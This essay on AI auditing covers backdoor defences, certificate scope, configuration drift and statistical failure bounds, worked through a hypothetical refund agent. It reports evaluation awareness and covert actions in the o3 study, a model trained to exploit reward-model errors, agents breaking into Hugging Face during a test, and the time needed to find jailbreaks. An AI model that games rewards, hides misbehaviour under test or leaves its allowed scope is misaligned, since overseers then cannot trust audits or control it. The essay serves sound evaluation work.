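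They explain the idea with a program that adds and subtracts but gets a random 15 per cent of its sums wrong. To add 17 and 25, the user picks a random number, such as 6, and has the program work out 17 + 6 = 23, then 25 − 6 = 19, and finally 23 + 19 = 42. Each of the three steps has a 15 per cent risk of error, so the final result is wrong at most about 45 per cent of the time. If the user repeats this with new random numbers, the most common result will almost certainly be right. An attacker who has corrupted the answer to 17 + 25 gains almost nothing, because the user almost never gives the program that sum.

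The method for AI models likewise replaces a suspicious question with random ones and combines the answers. It needs no access to the weights, but the customer has to know that the model is accurate on average, which a modest number of tests can establish. The correct answers must also follow a simple mathematical pattern, such as being close to a linear or polynomial formula. Some forecasts of prices or temperatures might meet this requirement, but nobody has such a formula for the right reply to a complaint.

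Another approach is to inspect each input as it arrives and reject those that seem to trigger a backdoor. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, analysed this as a game in which the attacker's method must work for a randomly chosen trigger. The defender sees the weights and one input, and must decide whether that input is the trigger. They proved that an efficient defence exists whenever the type of function is efficiently learnable from examples. They also proved, again under cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient defence works for all functions that a computer can evaluate quickly. Some types of function are easier to defend than to learn, so defenders have some room for progress.

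### Consequences for auditors and provers

Auditors who only question a model cannot turn a list of good answers into a guarantee about every input unless they know something about how the model's answers are related. Random tests can support a weaker claim about how often failures occur.

Auditors also cannot assume that access to the weights would expose a dishonest developer, so they would need evidence about the training itself. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a developer could prove cryptographically that it had carried out an agreed training procedure correctly. Producing the proof would take much more work than the training, and the approach is much harder to use when the customer also relies on the developer's expertise to design the procedure. Company-wide auditors could instead examine training records and question staff, though this would give them evidence rather than proof.

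The theorems rule out a fast tool that gives the right verdict on every network. Any sound tool will reject some safe systems or take too long to check them. A rejection therefore does not show that a system is unsafe, and a developer may have to simplify or redesign a safe system to get it certified. The theorems do not rule out a proof about one particular language model.

The proof about the payment software would still hold even if the language model had an undetectable backdoor. But the backdoor could make the agent lie to a customer about the right to a refund, and the payment software would not prevent this.

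## Do findings hold outside what was examined?

Even if the laboratory tests the refund agent for 25 days, makes no mistakes and writes an accurate report, the shop can still go wrong by applying the report to something the testers did not examine. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, which means drawing a conclusion about a whole system from a study of one part or a simplified version of it. They warn that auditors are prone to examine what is easy to see instead of what is risky.

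Accurate findings can also go out of date when somebody changes the system. Learned systems carry a further risk, because a model may behave well during an examination and differently in use.

### Parts left out

A frontier developer runs many systems. Besides the public product, it may have unfinished versions, research models, previews for partners, versions adapted for individual customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than any customer gets. Auditors who examine only the flagship product may correctly report that it is well controlled while a partner's preview runs with weaker filters. Brundage and colleagues call this portfolio blindness. The shop would have the same problem if it used the certified agent on its main website and an older copy, without the email filter, for its trade customers.

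Components that are safe on their own can also be unsafe in combination. A model may refuse a harmful request in a chat but carry it out when other software splits the work into small steps and passes the results from one tool to the next. Suppose the refund agent reveals a customer's purchases only to someone who gives the order number, and the shop then adds a search tool that finds order numbers by surname. Each part works as intended, but together they let anyone who knows a customer's surname see that customer's purchases. Examining a model alone can also overstate the risk, since strong controls around it may keep the risk low even when the model has worrying abilities.

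The third omission is theft. A developer may protect its public service with logins, usage limits and monitoring, but guard the computers that store the model's weights much less carefully. Readers of a favourable report on the public safeguards then learn little about the harm a thief could do with a copied model. According to Brundage and colleagues, thieves have already stolen research-related intellectual property from at least two frontier AI companies, and there are probably other cases the public does not know about.

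These errors are part of their case for company-wide audits, which is strong if the question is how much risk the company creates. The shop's question about its 200-euro limit is narrower, and an auditor could answer it by examining the payment software, the staff accounts and the bank connection. Even a company-wide audit has a limited scope, because customers connect the model to tools the developer has never seen.

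### The Windows 2000 certificate

In conventional security, one well-documented certificate did not match how people used the product. Microsoft's Windows 2000 operating system passed a Common Criteria evaluation in October 2002 at the fourth level, with an additional requirement on repairing flaws. The National Information Assurance Partnership's *Common Criteria Evaluation and Validation Scheme Validation Report* (2002) lists three evaluated editions, each with the third service pack and one extra fix. The laboratory ran Microsoft's entire automated test suite on five configurations and wrote its own tests for areas that Microsoft's tests seemed to cover poorly.

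The requirements came from a protection profile, the National Security Agency's *Controlled Access Protection Profile* (1999). The agency intended it for a "non-hostile and well-managed user community" and to protect against accidental or casual attempts to breach security. It expressly excluded determined attacks by hostile, well-funded opponents. The profile lists no threats because the agency derived the requirements from general policies, such as giving people access only to information they need for their work.

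It made demanding assumptions: authorised users would cooperate, administrators would be neither careless nor hostile, and every computer that exchanged data with the certified system would be under the same management and security rules. The two official documents differ a little about users. The National Information Assurance Partnership wrote that users might try to get round the controls, though it still described the surroundings as relatively benign. Both documents assume that the whole network is under one management, which is no longer true once an office connects its computers to the internet.

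Microsoft (2002) announced the result four days after the date of the report, as a certification for the "broadest set of real-world scenarios" that any operating system had achieved. In August 2003, a worm called Blaster began spreading between Windows computers without any action by their users, through a flaw in Windows NT, 2000 and XP. The Washington Times (2003) put the cost to businesses at more than $500 million, but warned that such losses are hard to calculate. That figure includes computers running versions of Windows other than 2000. The newspaper also reported that Maryland's Motor Vehicle Administration had closed for a day.

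The evaluators had made no claim about attacks from strangers' computers, so Blaster does not prove that they did their work badly. But anyone who took the certificate as a sign that Windows 2000 was safe on the internet relied on it for something it did not cover. The certified configuration also predated the patch that Microsoft released on 16 July 2003, almost four weeks before the worm appeared. Administrators who installed the patch were better protected but no longer ran the exact version the laboratory had tested.

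### The Balancer theft

Balancer is a blockchain program that lets people trade cryptocurrencies with shared pools of money. In November 2025 attackers stole more than $120 million from one type of pool, the Composable Stable Pools, according to Brener, Lo Buglio and colleagues (2025) of the security firm OpenZeppelin. Two well-known firms had audited Balancer's code. OpenZeppelin had examined it before the developers introduced the weakness that the attackers used. Trail of Bits had reviewed the affected type of pool in September 2022, but its report listed part of the code, the Stable Math library, as out of scope.

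The attackers profited from rounding errors. A computer that divides an amount of money must round the result, and if it rounds in the trader's favour, the pool loses a tiny sum. A loss of one unit is a millionth of a pool of a million units but a tenth of a pool of ten, and an attacker may be able to repeat the trade many times. Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025) explains that such an error can look unimportant when an automated test first finds it and become profitable only in a nearly empty pool with particular settings.

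Scope was only part of the problem. Trail of Bits also writes that the attackers used a vulnerability it had reported in an audit. Somebody therefore knew about the weakness, but its importance depended on how the pools were set up. An investor who only counted audits would have seen two reputable names. To learn how little protection the audits offered, the investor would have had to compare the dates and exclusions in the reports with the code that now held the money. Both firms have a reputation to defend in their accounts, but readers can check the dates and exclusions against the original reports.

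### Is a declared limit the auditor's fault?

In both cases the auditors had declared their limits, so they can reasonably reply that readers who ignored those limits are at fault. Windows customers could learn the assumptions about users, staff and premises without finding the protection profile, because Microsoft's guide for administrators, *Chapter 3. Administering Windows 2000 Security*, lists them one by one.

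The best-known critic of the certificate was Jonathan Shapiro, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University. In *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, he wrote that the profile amounted to telling users to keep the computer off the internet, avoid email, and install nothing unless they trusted its developer completely. He accepted that Windows met the requirements but objected that they were inadequate. He argued that a higher level of assurance would not have helped, because it would only have made buyers more certain that Windows met weak requirements.

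Shapiro's argument partly supports the auditors' defence, because he based it on the published limits. He also acknowledged that there was no more complete profile for operating systems, and that commercial systems based on Unix were no better. He was less fair to the evaluators when he compared a purchase at this level to buying a house without an inspection. Running a full test suite on five configurations is a kind of inspection, even if it reveals less than a close reading of the code. Shapiro was developing a rival operating system, which he expected to reach the highest level.

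Jarvis (2004), in *On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, complained that people kept citing Shapiro's article whenever Common Criteria was in the news. He wrote that they misunderstood, and often overstated, what a certificate and its level mean for a product's security. Readers can make that mistake by taking a pass as proof of general security or an evaluation's limits as proof that the work was worthless.

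The defence holds for the auditors' honesty, but it is weaker as a description of how people buy software, because sellers advertise the pass and leave the conditions to the manual. After observing that Microsoft had "heavily touted" its certificate, Redmond Channel Partner's *Windows and Common Criteria* (2003) had to ask what the certificate meant. An assumption is also of little use to a buyer who cannot satisfy it. An administrator who read in 2002 that all connected computers must be under one management could either disconnect from the internet or conclude that the certificate did not apply.

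Certification bodies could reduce the problem by putting the main condition in the same sentence as the result. The refund agent's certificate might begin, "Tested against customers who can send email, but not against staff or the model's supplier." Few shops would print that on their websites, but their insurers and business customers would find it useful.

### Change after the audit

A reader who respects every limit still needs to know whether the audited system is the one in use. Brundage and colleagues point out that a developer can change how a product behaves without changing the model's weights, which is known as configuration drift. The developer might edit the standing instructions, relax a filter, connect a new tool or database, give the model a memory of earlier conversations, or send some users' questions to a different model at busy times. Auditors can make a related mistake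 before the certificate is issued, by testing a trial installation and assuming that customers will get the same settings.

Drift is hard for the refund shop to notice because much of it can happen at the supplier's end. If the supplier replaces a filter, for example, the shop's records will show no change. The shop's contract could require the supplier to give notice of changes. The shop could also send the agent the same few hundred test emails every night and look for a shift in the replies, although this check might miss a change that affects only unusual emails.

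Brundage and colleagues propose that conclusions lapse when their conditions change. Somebody would then have to keep a current record of those conditions, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers reach the system. Brundage and colleagues also want criteria, written in advance, for which changes are material, meaning important enough to require a new examination. After a material change, the certificate would be flagged or downgraded until somebody had reviewed it. A supervising body could publish each company's current status and latest audit conclusions on a website, so that buyers would not have to rely on an old PDF.

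Other fields have similar rules. An aviation company whose organisation no longer meets the requirements has to apply for an amendment to its approval, and companies with an information security certificate have to maintain their controls and correct weaknesses as conditions change. But AI developers change their products far more often, and the effects may be subtle or build up gradually. Accountants have thresholds for when an error is large enough to matter, but nobody has agreed on a comparable threshold for language models, such as how much more capable a model may become before the old results no longer count.

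A strict rule that suspended certificates after every edit would make them nearly useless to a shop that edits its instructions every week, while a lenient rule would let many small edits add up to a system that nobody has examined. One solution is to let each conclusion lapse separately. The proof that the payment software enforces the 200-euro limit does not depend on the language model's instructions, so it would still hold if their wording changed. The finding that the agent did not mislead customers in 25 days of testing depends heavily on those instructions, so after an edit the laboratory should at least repeat the tests that came closest to failing. Giving the agent a new tool that can pay out money would put both conclusions in doubt.

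### A valid proof about known data

Audit findings can fail to hold even without drift, where the system changes after the audit, because a dishonest developer could build a model that performs well only on the auditor's data. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can happen even when the audit includes a valid cryptographic proof.

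Zero-knowledge proofs let a company demonstrate something about a model without revealing the model. The company first makes a commitment, which hides the model but prevents the company from later swapping it for another. It then gives the auditor a proof that the committed model has, say, 95 per cent accuracy on a set of test cases. The proof reveals nothing else about the model. Customers can later demand a proof that each answer comes from the same model, so the company cannot pass the audit with one model and sell another.

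Luck and colleagues imagine an insurer that saves money by rejecting claims and knows the auditor's test cases in advance. The insurer adds those cases to its training data with the correct answers, along with slightly altered copies of each, all marked "reject". If the auditor's file includes a justified claim for 1,200 euros, the insurer might add otherwise identical claims for 1,199 and 1,201 euros with the wrong answer. It then trains a decision tree, a model that sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions, until every branch ends in cases with the same answer.

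The tree gives the right answer on every test case. It approves a claim if all the claim's numbers are very close to those of a test case that deserves approval, and rejects every other claim. The insurer can truthfully prove that it trained the model correctly on its data and that the model passed the test. The fraud is in the choice of training data, which neither proof covers. This also weakens a remedy for backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues suggested, a cryptographic proof that the developer followed an agreed training procedure. The proof would also have to cover where the data came from.

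Luck and colleagues ran experiments on six public datasets covering subjects such as credit and crime. They normally gave the auditor 1,000 cases and kept 30 per cent of each dataset to test the model on new cases. One model was more than 99 per cent accurate on the audit data but less than 30 per cent accurate on the new data, where guessing at random between the two possible answers would have been about 50 per cent accurate.

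A variant of the attack made unfair models look fair. The difference between men's and women's rates of favourable answers was close to zero on the audit data and close to its maximum of one on new data. The attacker could also add extra copies of the audit cases to the training data, so that a standard statistical test found no difference between the two sets. Most of the experiments used decision trees, and the results for neural networks are preliminary.

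Of nine earlier proposals for such proofs, six were at least partly vulnerable. Three of the six described the procedure in too little detail for a definite verdict but mentioned public test data, which a company could study beforehand. Luck and colleagues stress that the mathematics is correct. But the proofs establish a property of the model on one dataset, and a buyer wants to know about cases that have not arisen yet.

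### Commit first, then choose the test

The repair is to change the order of the steps:

1. The company commits to its model.
2. The auditor draws new test cases at random from the kind of cases the model will handle.
3. The company proves that the committed model passes on them.

Since the company has to fix the model before anyone selects the test cases, it cannot tailor one to the other. The result on the sample then supports a conclusion about other cases of the same kind. Let *t* be the highest acceptable error rate, *n* the number of test cases and *δ* a margin for chance. The auditor passes the model if its error rate in the sample is at most *t* + *δ*. For a model fixed in advance, the probability that the sample gives an error rate more than *δ* away from the true one is at most

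2*e*^(−2*nδ*²).

A model whose true error rate is *t* or lower will therefore almost always pass, and one whose rate is above *t* + 2*δ* will almost always fail. With 10,000 cases and a margin of 0.02, the bound is 2*e*⁻⁸, or about 0.0007. If the shop accepts misleading replies in up to 5 per cent of cases, an agent that misleads customers in more than 9 per cent of cases has less than one chance in a thousand of passing. Halving the margin while keeping the same bound requires four times as many cases.

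Somebody would have to judge all those replies from the refund agent. At two minutes each, 10,000 replies would take 333 hours, or about 42 working days, and the laboratory's entire budget is 25. The cases can also be used for only one audit if the company learns much about them, because it could prepare its next model for them. Luck and colleagues therefore conclude that a reliable audit system needs a continuous supply of fresh data.

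The guarantee covers only averages over a fixed kind of input. It does not cover a customer who searches for the one email that deceives the agent, and it is no longer justified if the shop starts serving a different group of customers. The commitment fixes the model but not the instructions, filters and tools around it, unless the auditor insists on including them.

The repair also fails for some properties. Some training methods protect privacy by adding enough random noise to hide the influence of any single record. If a company secretly includes one person's record many times, the combined influence may be too strong for the noise to hide, even though the company followed the training method exactly. Fresh test data would not solve this, because the company has to choose the training data. Luck and colleagues suggest that individuals could sign their records cryptographically, which would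 expose the duplicates, but they leave an efficient version to future research.

### Models that recognise a test

Test cases drawn from real use also give a model few clues that it is being tested. But ordinary mail doesn't contain every situation that laboratories need to test. To learn whether the refund agent would hide an expensive mistake from the shop's owner, they would probably have to invent both the mistake and the owner. A language model has been trained on a lot of text about AI tests and may notice that the situation looks artificial. This is called evaluation awareness, and it matters if the model behaves better when it suspects a test.

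In September 2025, OpenAI and the evaluator Apollo Research published a study of covert actions by AI models, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. Across 26 evaluations with more than 180 settings, OpenAI's o3 model took such actions in 13 per cent of cases. After training designed to prevent them, the rate was 0.4 per cent.

The researchers could not rule out that part of this apparent thirtyfold improvement came from models recognising the tests. The models' written reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be a test, and the researchers found evidence that this awareness reduced covert actions and that its absence increased them. The 0.4 per cent figure may therefore be accurate for those evaluations but understate the rate in ordinary use.

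Reading a model's reasoning is only a partial remedy, because the model can recognise a test without writing that down. Testers with access to the model's internal activity can try to suppress the recognition itself. When Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, the model misbehaved somewhat more often in some tests. This gives auditors a practical reason to ask for white-box access, although they still have to identify the right internal activity to suppress.

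Brundage and colleagues ask auditors to use test conditions that resemble real use and to confirm that the system they tested is the one customers get. Both steps make it harder for the system to recognise a test. The refund shop could mix staged emails into a normal day's mail and leave the agent connected to its usual tools, with a payment account that has no real money in it. The agent might still notice something odd about a staged email, but it would have to pick it out from hundreds of real ones.

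### Looking for an objective that someone has hidden

Auditors would worry less about how a model behaves under test if they could find out its objective. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether this is possible, using a model they had given a hidden objective. Developers often train language models using reward models, which are programs that score answers and make mistakes. The researchers taught the model about such mistakes and then trained it to exploit some of them. It learned to produce whatever the reward models would score highly, including by exploiting mistakes that training had not rewarded it for exploiting.

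Four teams then examined the model without knowing its objective or how the researchers had trained it. Three discovered the objective. Their methods included searching the training data, trying to provoke revealing answers, and breaking the network's internal activity into patterns people can interpret. The team that failed had only black-box access and could not see the training data.

Four teams are too few to measure how much each kind of access helps, but the result is consistent with the argument for giving auditors deeper access. The experiment was also easier than a real audit in one respect, because the researchers knew the hidden objective and could tell the teams whether they had found it. An auditor who finds no hidden objective in a commercial model cannot check that result against a known answer.

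Automation may let auditors repeat the search more often. Later in 2025 Anthropic reported that an AI agent solved the same problem in 13 per cent of its attempts, and that pooling the findings of many investigations raised the success rate to 42 per cent. A single automated audit that found nothing would therefore have been weak evidence that nothing was hidden in the model.

### Agents that leave the test

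So far, auditors have decided what is in scope, but an agent that can use a computer may act outside it. During a security evaluation in 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, which was not part of the exercise.

One such incident shows that writing a boundary into a test plan is not enough to enforce it, though we can't infer from it how often agents go beyond a test. A payment terminal on a laboratory bench stays within the scope of its evaluation because it has no means of leaving, but an agent with network access and a task to complete may find a route that its testers did not know about. Testers therefore need technical barriers as well as instructions.

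In a test of the refund agent, the laboratory could give it a bank account without real money, block all other outside connections and keep the test records on a separate computer. If the agent got past these barriers, the testers would have to reconsider the results they had already collected, because an agent that can reach other companies' computers may also be able to reach the software that scores it.

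## What can a fixed amount of testing time show?

Suppose the refund agent stays inside its test environment and handles every test email correctly. The shop still wants to know how often the agent might fail with real customers. A perfect score puts an upper limit on the failure rate, and that limit depends on how many tests the laboratory ran. A similar calculation works when experts spend an agreed number of days trying to trick the agent without success.

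### No failures in *n* tests

Let *p* be the probability that the agent fails in a conversation drawn at random from its normal work. If the conversations are independent, *n* of them all go well with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians rule out any failure rate that would produce a clean series less than 5 per cent of the time. The highest rate they cannot rule out satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so

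*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This is the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate, and statisticians call the approximation the rule of three. After 10,000 clean conversations the bound is 3 in 10,000. A service that handles a million conversations a day could therefore still fail 300 times a day.

The rule is familiar in medicine. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it, for series of more than 30 patients, to surgeons who claimed that none of their patients had died or suffered complications. The true rate may be much lower than the bound, or even zero. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several such bounds compounds the pessimism, so adding up the bounds for ten kinds of failure would give an exaggerated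 total.

For the refund agent, *n* is limited by the time it takes to judge the replies. One person who spends two minutes on each can judge 6,000 replies in 25 eight-hour working days. If none of them misleads a customer, the bound is 1 in 2,000, so a shop that receives 1,000 emails a day might still mislead a customer every other day on average. A computer can check the 200-euro limit by comparing each payment with the list of approvals. The laboratory could therefore run a million test emails and, if it found no violations, get a bound of 3 in a million.

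The calculation also assumes that the agent behaves the same way in the test as it does at work, which may be false if it recognises the test. A thousand versions of the same complaint provide much less evidence than a thousand separate complaints. The bound applies to an average, so the shop can infer little from it about how the agent will handle an email that an attacker has chosen.

### Very low failure rates

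For some systems, even 3 in a million is far too high. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a control system that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. If the failure rate is constant, a system that just meets this requirement runs for about 10 billion hours on average before it fails. Observing one failure would take an average of 1.14 million years with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running in parallel.

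A limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours is less extreme than it looks. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculated that at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

Repairing each bug and extrapolating from the improvement is unlikely to save developers much time, because frequent faults show up first and each later repair removes a rarer one. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an earlier experiment in which a program's failure rate fell from 98 per cent of inputs after the first repair to 0.08 per cent after the sixth. If that trend continued, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation target, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini saw the same diminishing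 returns in a military-style command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

A repair can also introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini write that testers have to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure before they can be confident that it has no new fault. This is a bigger problem for a learned system, because retraining can change replies that have nothing to do with the original mistake. After retraining, the laboratory has good reason to restart its count of failure-free testing time from zero.

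Combining two imperfect safeguards can also avoid a huge test series, but only if their errors are independent. Suppose a second language model checks the agent's replies, and each model goes wrong once in a thousand cases. If their errors are independent, a misleading reply gets past both only once in a million. Butler and Finelli examined this idea for programs that separate teams had written to the same specification. In the best-known experiment, 27 such programs processed a million inputs, and they failed together much more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Two language models trained on similar text could well make similar mistakes too. Without independence, the laboratory has to test the combination directly, which takes the original number of tests.

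Butler and Finelli found one exception. If a system receives only one input a month and a test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be about enough for the one-in-a-billion target. The refund agent is closer to this case than a flight computer is, because a laboratory can run many copies of it and quickly send them a year's worth of emails. But someone or something still has to check whether each answer is right.

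That difficulty matters more now that computing is cheaper. Littlewood and Strigini noted in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that testers could now simulate very long periods of use. Confidence then depends on whether the test equipment and the program that judges the answers are trustworthy. If the program misses half of all misleading replies at random, the bound only doubles to 6/*n*. But if it never detects one kind of false statement, no number of tests can bound how often that kind occurs.

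They also corrected readers who had attributed a fixed limit to them, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. The limit depends on the system, the evidence and the money available. If nobody can demonstrate that a system meets a requirement, they think society can refuse to deploy it or openly accept a less strict requirement. The shop may be content with 1 in 2,000, since it can make up for most misleading replies with an apology and a refund. One failure may be too many for a model that could help someone make a weapon, so the same bound would be useless there.

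### Thirty days of searching without a find

Laboratories in fixed-time schemes spend many of their days on deliberate attacks. Suppose skilled testers find working attacks at a constant average rate of *r* per hour. They then find none in *T* hours with probability *e*^(−*rT*). Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the 95 per cent upper bound

*r* ≈ 3/*T*.

If the true rate is at this bound, an equally skilled attacker who also spends *T* hours succeeds with probability 1 − *e*⁻³, or 95 per cent. A search that finds nothing therefore cannot rule out, at the usual level of confidence, that such an attacker is this likely to succeed.

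An audit of 30 eight-hour person-days gives *T* = 240 hours. The bound is 3/240 = 0.0125 finds per hour, or one find per 80 hours of work.

The bound describes the worst case that the test has not excluded. Littlewood and Strigini instead interpret a test without failures by starting from the reader's prior beliefs. If someone has no prior opinion about a program's failure rate and sees it run for *t*₀ hours without failing, they should expect it to run for another *t* hours without failing with probability *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). After 240 hours without a failure, the chance of another 240 is one half. Under the assumptions above, the formula also applies to hours of searching.

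| Attacker's working time | Chance of success if the rate is at the upper bound | Chance of success for a reader with no prior opinion |
|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 10% | 3% |
| 80 hours | 63% | 25% |
| 240 hours | 95% | 50% |
| 2,400 hours | almost 100% | 91% |

The last row could be one person working for more than a year, or 300 customers who each try for a day.

The same calculation gives the testing time needed to support a chosen claim. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that an attacker has at most a 5 per cent chance of success, testers must search about 58 times as long as the attacker does and find nothing. They therefore need about 58 person-days to support that claim for one working day of attack, and the French and German schemes allow at most 60. For a working week of attack, they would need about 292 person-days.

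Each assumption behind these numbers can fail.

- **Equal skill.** Some attackers are better than the testers and most are probably worse. Testers may also have design documents or a version without filters, so they find attacks faster than an outsider could. For an outsider, the bound is then too pessimistic.
- **Constant rate.** People usually try their most promising ideas first, so finds become rarer as a search goes on. But the rate can jump when somebody publishes a new technique, or when the developer changes the system.
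- **Independence.** Two testers who learned their trade at the same firm may spend their hours on the same ideas. Their 240 hours then cover less ground than 240 hours from people with different backgrounds.

Time also matters because an attack is only worth the effort if its result is still useful when it succeeds. ENISA gives the example of a smartcard whose issuer blocks it within days of a reported loss. Extracting the card's individual key in a week would achieve nothing, but an attack on a key that opens the whole system may be worthwhile even if it takes a year. A wording that tricks the refund agent remains useful until the shop notices, so faster detection by staff would help even if the agent were no harder to trick.

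### Forecasting failures that did not occur in the test

The rule of three uses only whether each reply was good or bad, which is a small part of the available information. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same email can produce a good reply on one run and a bad one on the next. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures how likely each query is to produce the unwanted behaviour, even if it did not do so in the test.

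Testers can estimate this probability by asking for many answers to the same query. If they have access to the probabilities the model assigns to words, they can calculate the chance of one particular answer directly, which is much cheaper. They then look at how the highest probability grows with the number of queries. Let *Q*(*n*) be the value that the worst query in *n* typically reaches. Jones and colleagues assume that, for large *n*,

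−ln *Q*(*n*) = *c* · *n*^(−*k*),

and fit the constants *c* and *k* to the ten highest probabilities in the test. The assumption comes from extreme value theory, a branch of statistics about the largest values in a sample.

Invented figures for the refund agent show how the forecast works. Suppose −ln *Q* is 12 for the worst of 100 emails and 9 for the worst of 1,000. The worst of the 1,000 would then produce a misleading reply about once in 8,000 tries, so the laboratory would probably see nothing wrong. Each tenfold increase in emails multiplies −ln *Q* by 0.75. For a million emails it falls to 3.8, so the worst email would produce a misleading reply about 2 per cent of the time.

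Small probabilities also add up. If the agent receives a million emails and each has a one-in-a-million chance of getting a misleading reply, the chance of at least one misleading reply is 63 per cent. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, the total risk could be high even when no single query was likely to succeed.

They tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using another model to generate 100,000 queries for each. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast how likely the worst query in a set of 10,000 to 90,000 was to produce a particular harmful answer. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time. They were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the data. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates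 because they give developers false confidence.

The forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 on average, so some misses must have been very large. But most of the probabilities were tiny, and the forecasts differed from the true values by less than two percentage points on average. In a smaller but more realistic experiment, the researchers sampled whole answers and checked them for a revealing keyword. The forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time in 75 per cent of cases.

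The method also worked for models that nobody was attacking. The researchers gave a model 100,000 sets of standing instructions and asked it multiple-choice questions, such as whether to avoid being shut down. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 5 percentage points on average. The error was 14 points when no instructions in the small sample had made the bad choice likely, which is when a developer most needs a forecast.

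For a laboratory with 25 days, forecasting improves on counting failures. The laboratory could report that the agent passed 1,000 tests but that a failure is likely within the first 100,000 emails. Most of the researchers worked at Anthropic and used its models, so tests by others on other models would be valuable. The forecasts also cover only more queries of the same kind. Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who learn from each refusal, and the deployments they simulated were at most a thousand times larger than the test. Butler and Finelli's warning about extrapolation also applies, since a formula that fits measurable failure rates may be wrong for much lower ones.

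### How long do AI safeguards hold?

In published tests of language models, experts usually find a vulnerability, so testers rarely have to interpret a search that finds none. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how long its specialists need to find a universal jailbreak, a general way of getting round a model's safety rules. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, this time rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase. Every system that AISI tested was still vulnerable to some form of bypass.

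Xander Davies, who leads the team, reported in a talk, *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), that for some models the time rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. A single measurement of this kind depends heavily on luck. But if both figures came from single attempts, and discoveries came at the same constant rate in both, an increase this large would happen by chance only about once in 43 comparisons.

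Seven hours is still short compared with a fixed-time audit. If experts find an attack every seven hours on average, an equally skilled attacker has a 68 per cent chance of finding one in a working day. A team with 240 hours would almost certainly find several. For such a system, the time to the first successful attack is more informative than a pass or fail, because readers can compare it with the effort they expect from attackers.

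The figure applies only to what the experts were trying to obtain. Davies said that on the same model, his team needed about 5 hours for a narrow category of biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. He attributed the better protection to developers' effort and investment, and found only a weak correlation between a model's general ability and its resistance. Models with public weights were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. The shop's supplier may have put no effort or money into preventing refund fraud, so the shop should not assume that its agent will resist refund fraud for hours because the supplier's model resists questions about biology for that long.

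More recent results are of the same order of magnitude. In May 2026, AISI's team needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report published in The Indian Express.

Brundage and colleagues found that outside evaluators often have only days or a few weeks for such work. For comparison, ENISA expects one to three person-months of testing at its highest level of vulnerability assessment for a smartcard product built on an already certified chip. AISI published its findings on Anthropic's Mythos model six days after the company announced it in April 2026, but the institute often has access before a launch, so it may have tested for longer than six days.

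The search bound depends on the total hours worked, so even an exact number of weeks is not enough to calculate it. If two people work full-time for two weeks, or 160 hours in total, and find nothing, the bound is one find per 53 hours. If ten people work the same two weeks, or 800 hours in total, and find nothing, the bound is one find per 267 hours. Evaluators should therefore publish the total hours worked along with the dates, and say what access they had.

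### Does a person-day still measure an attacker?

Fixed-time schemes set the number of testing days by the strength of the expected attacker, which makes sense if attackers are also limited by working time. AISI's results in 2026 cast doubt on that assumption for attacks on computer networks. AISI measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human expert time, that the model can complete with a given reliability. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reported AISI's estimate that the horizon for cyber tasks at 80 per cent reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. AISI had previously estimated a doubling time of eight months.

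At that pace, the horizon grows almost sixfold in the year that BSI recommends between re-assessments. Two models released in spring 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, were well above the trend, and AISI did not know whether they marked a new trend. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* (2026) explains that the tests had become too easy to settle this, because the longest task would take an expert only 12 hours.

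AISI therefore built a harder test called Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong protections and no planted weaknesses. The models had to gain administrative control of the research department's Windows systems, starting from a machine with network access but no passwords. AISI spent five months building the network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed.

On 1 December 2026 it announced that two models had succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026). Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed, with medians of 42.6 hours and $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

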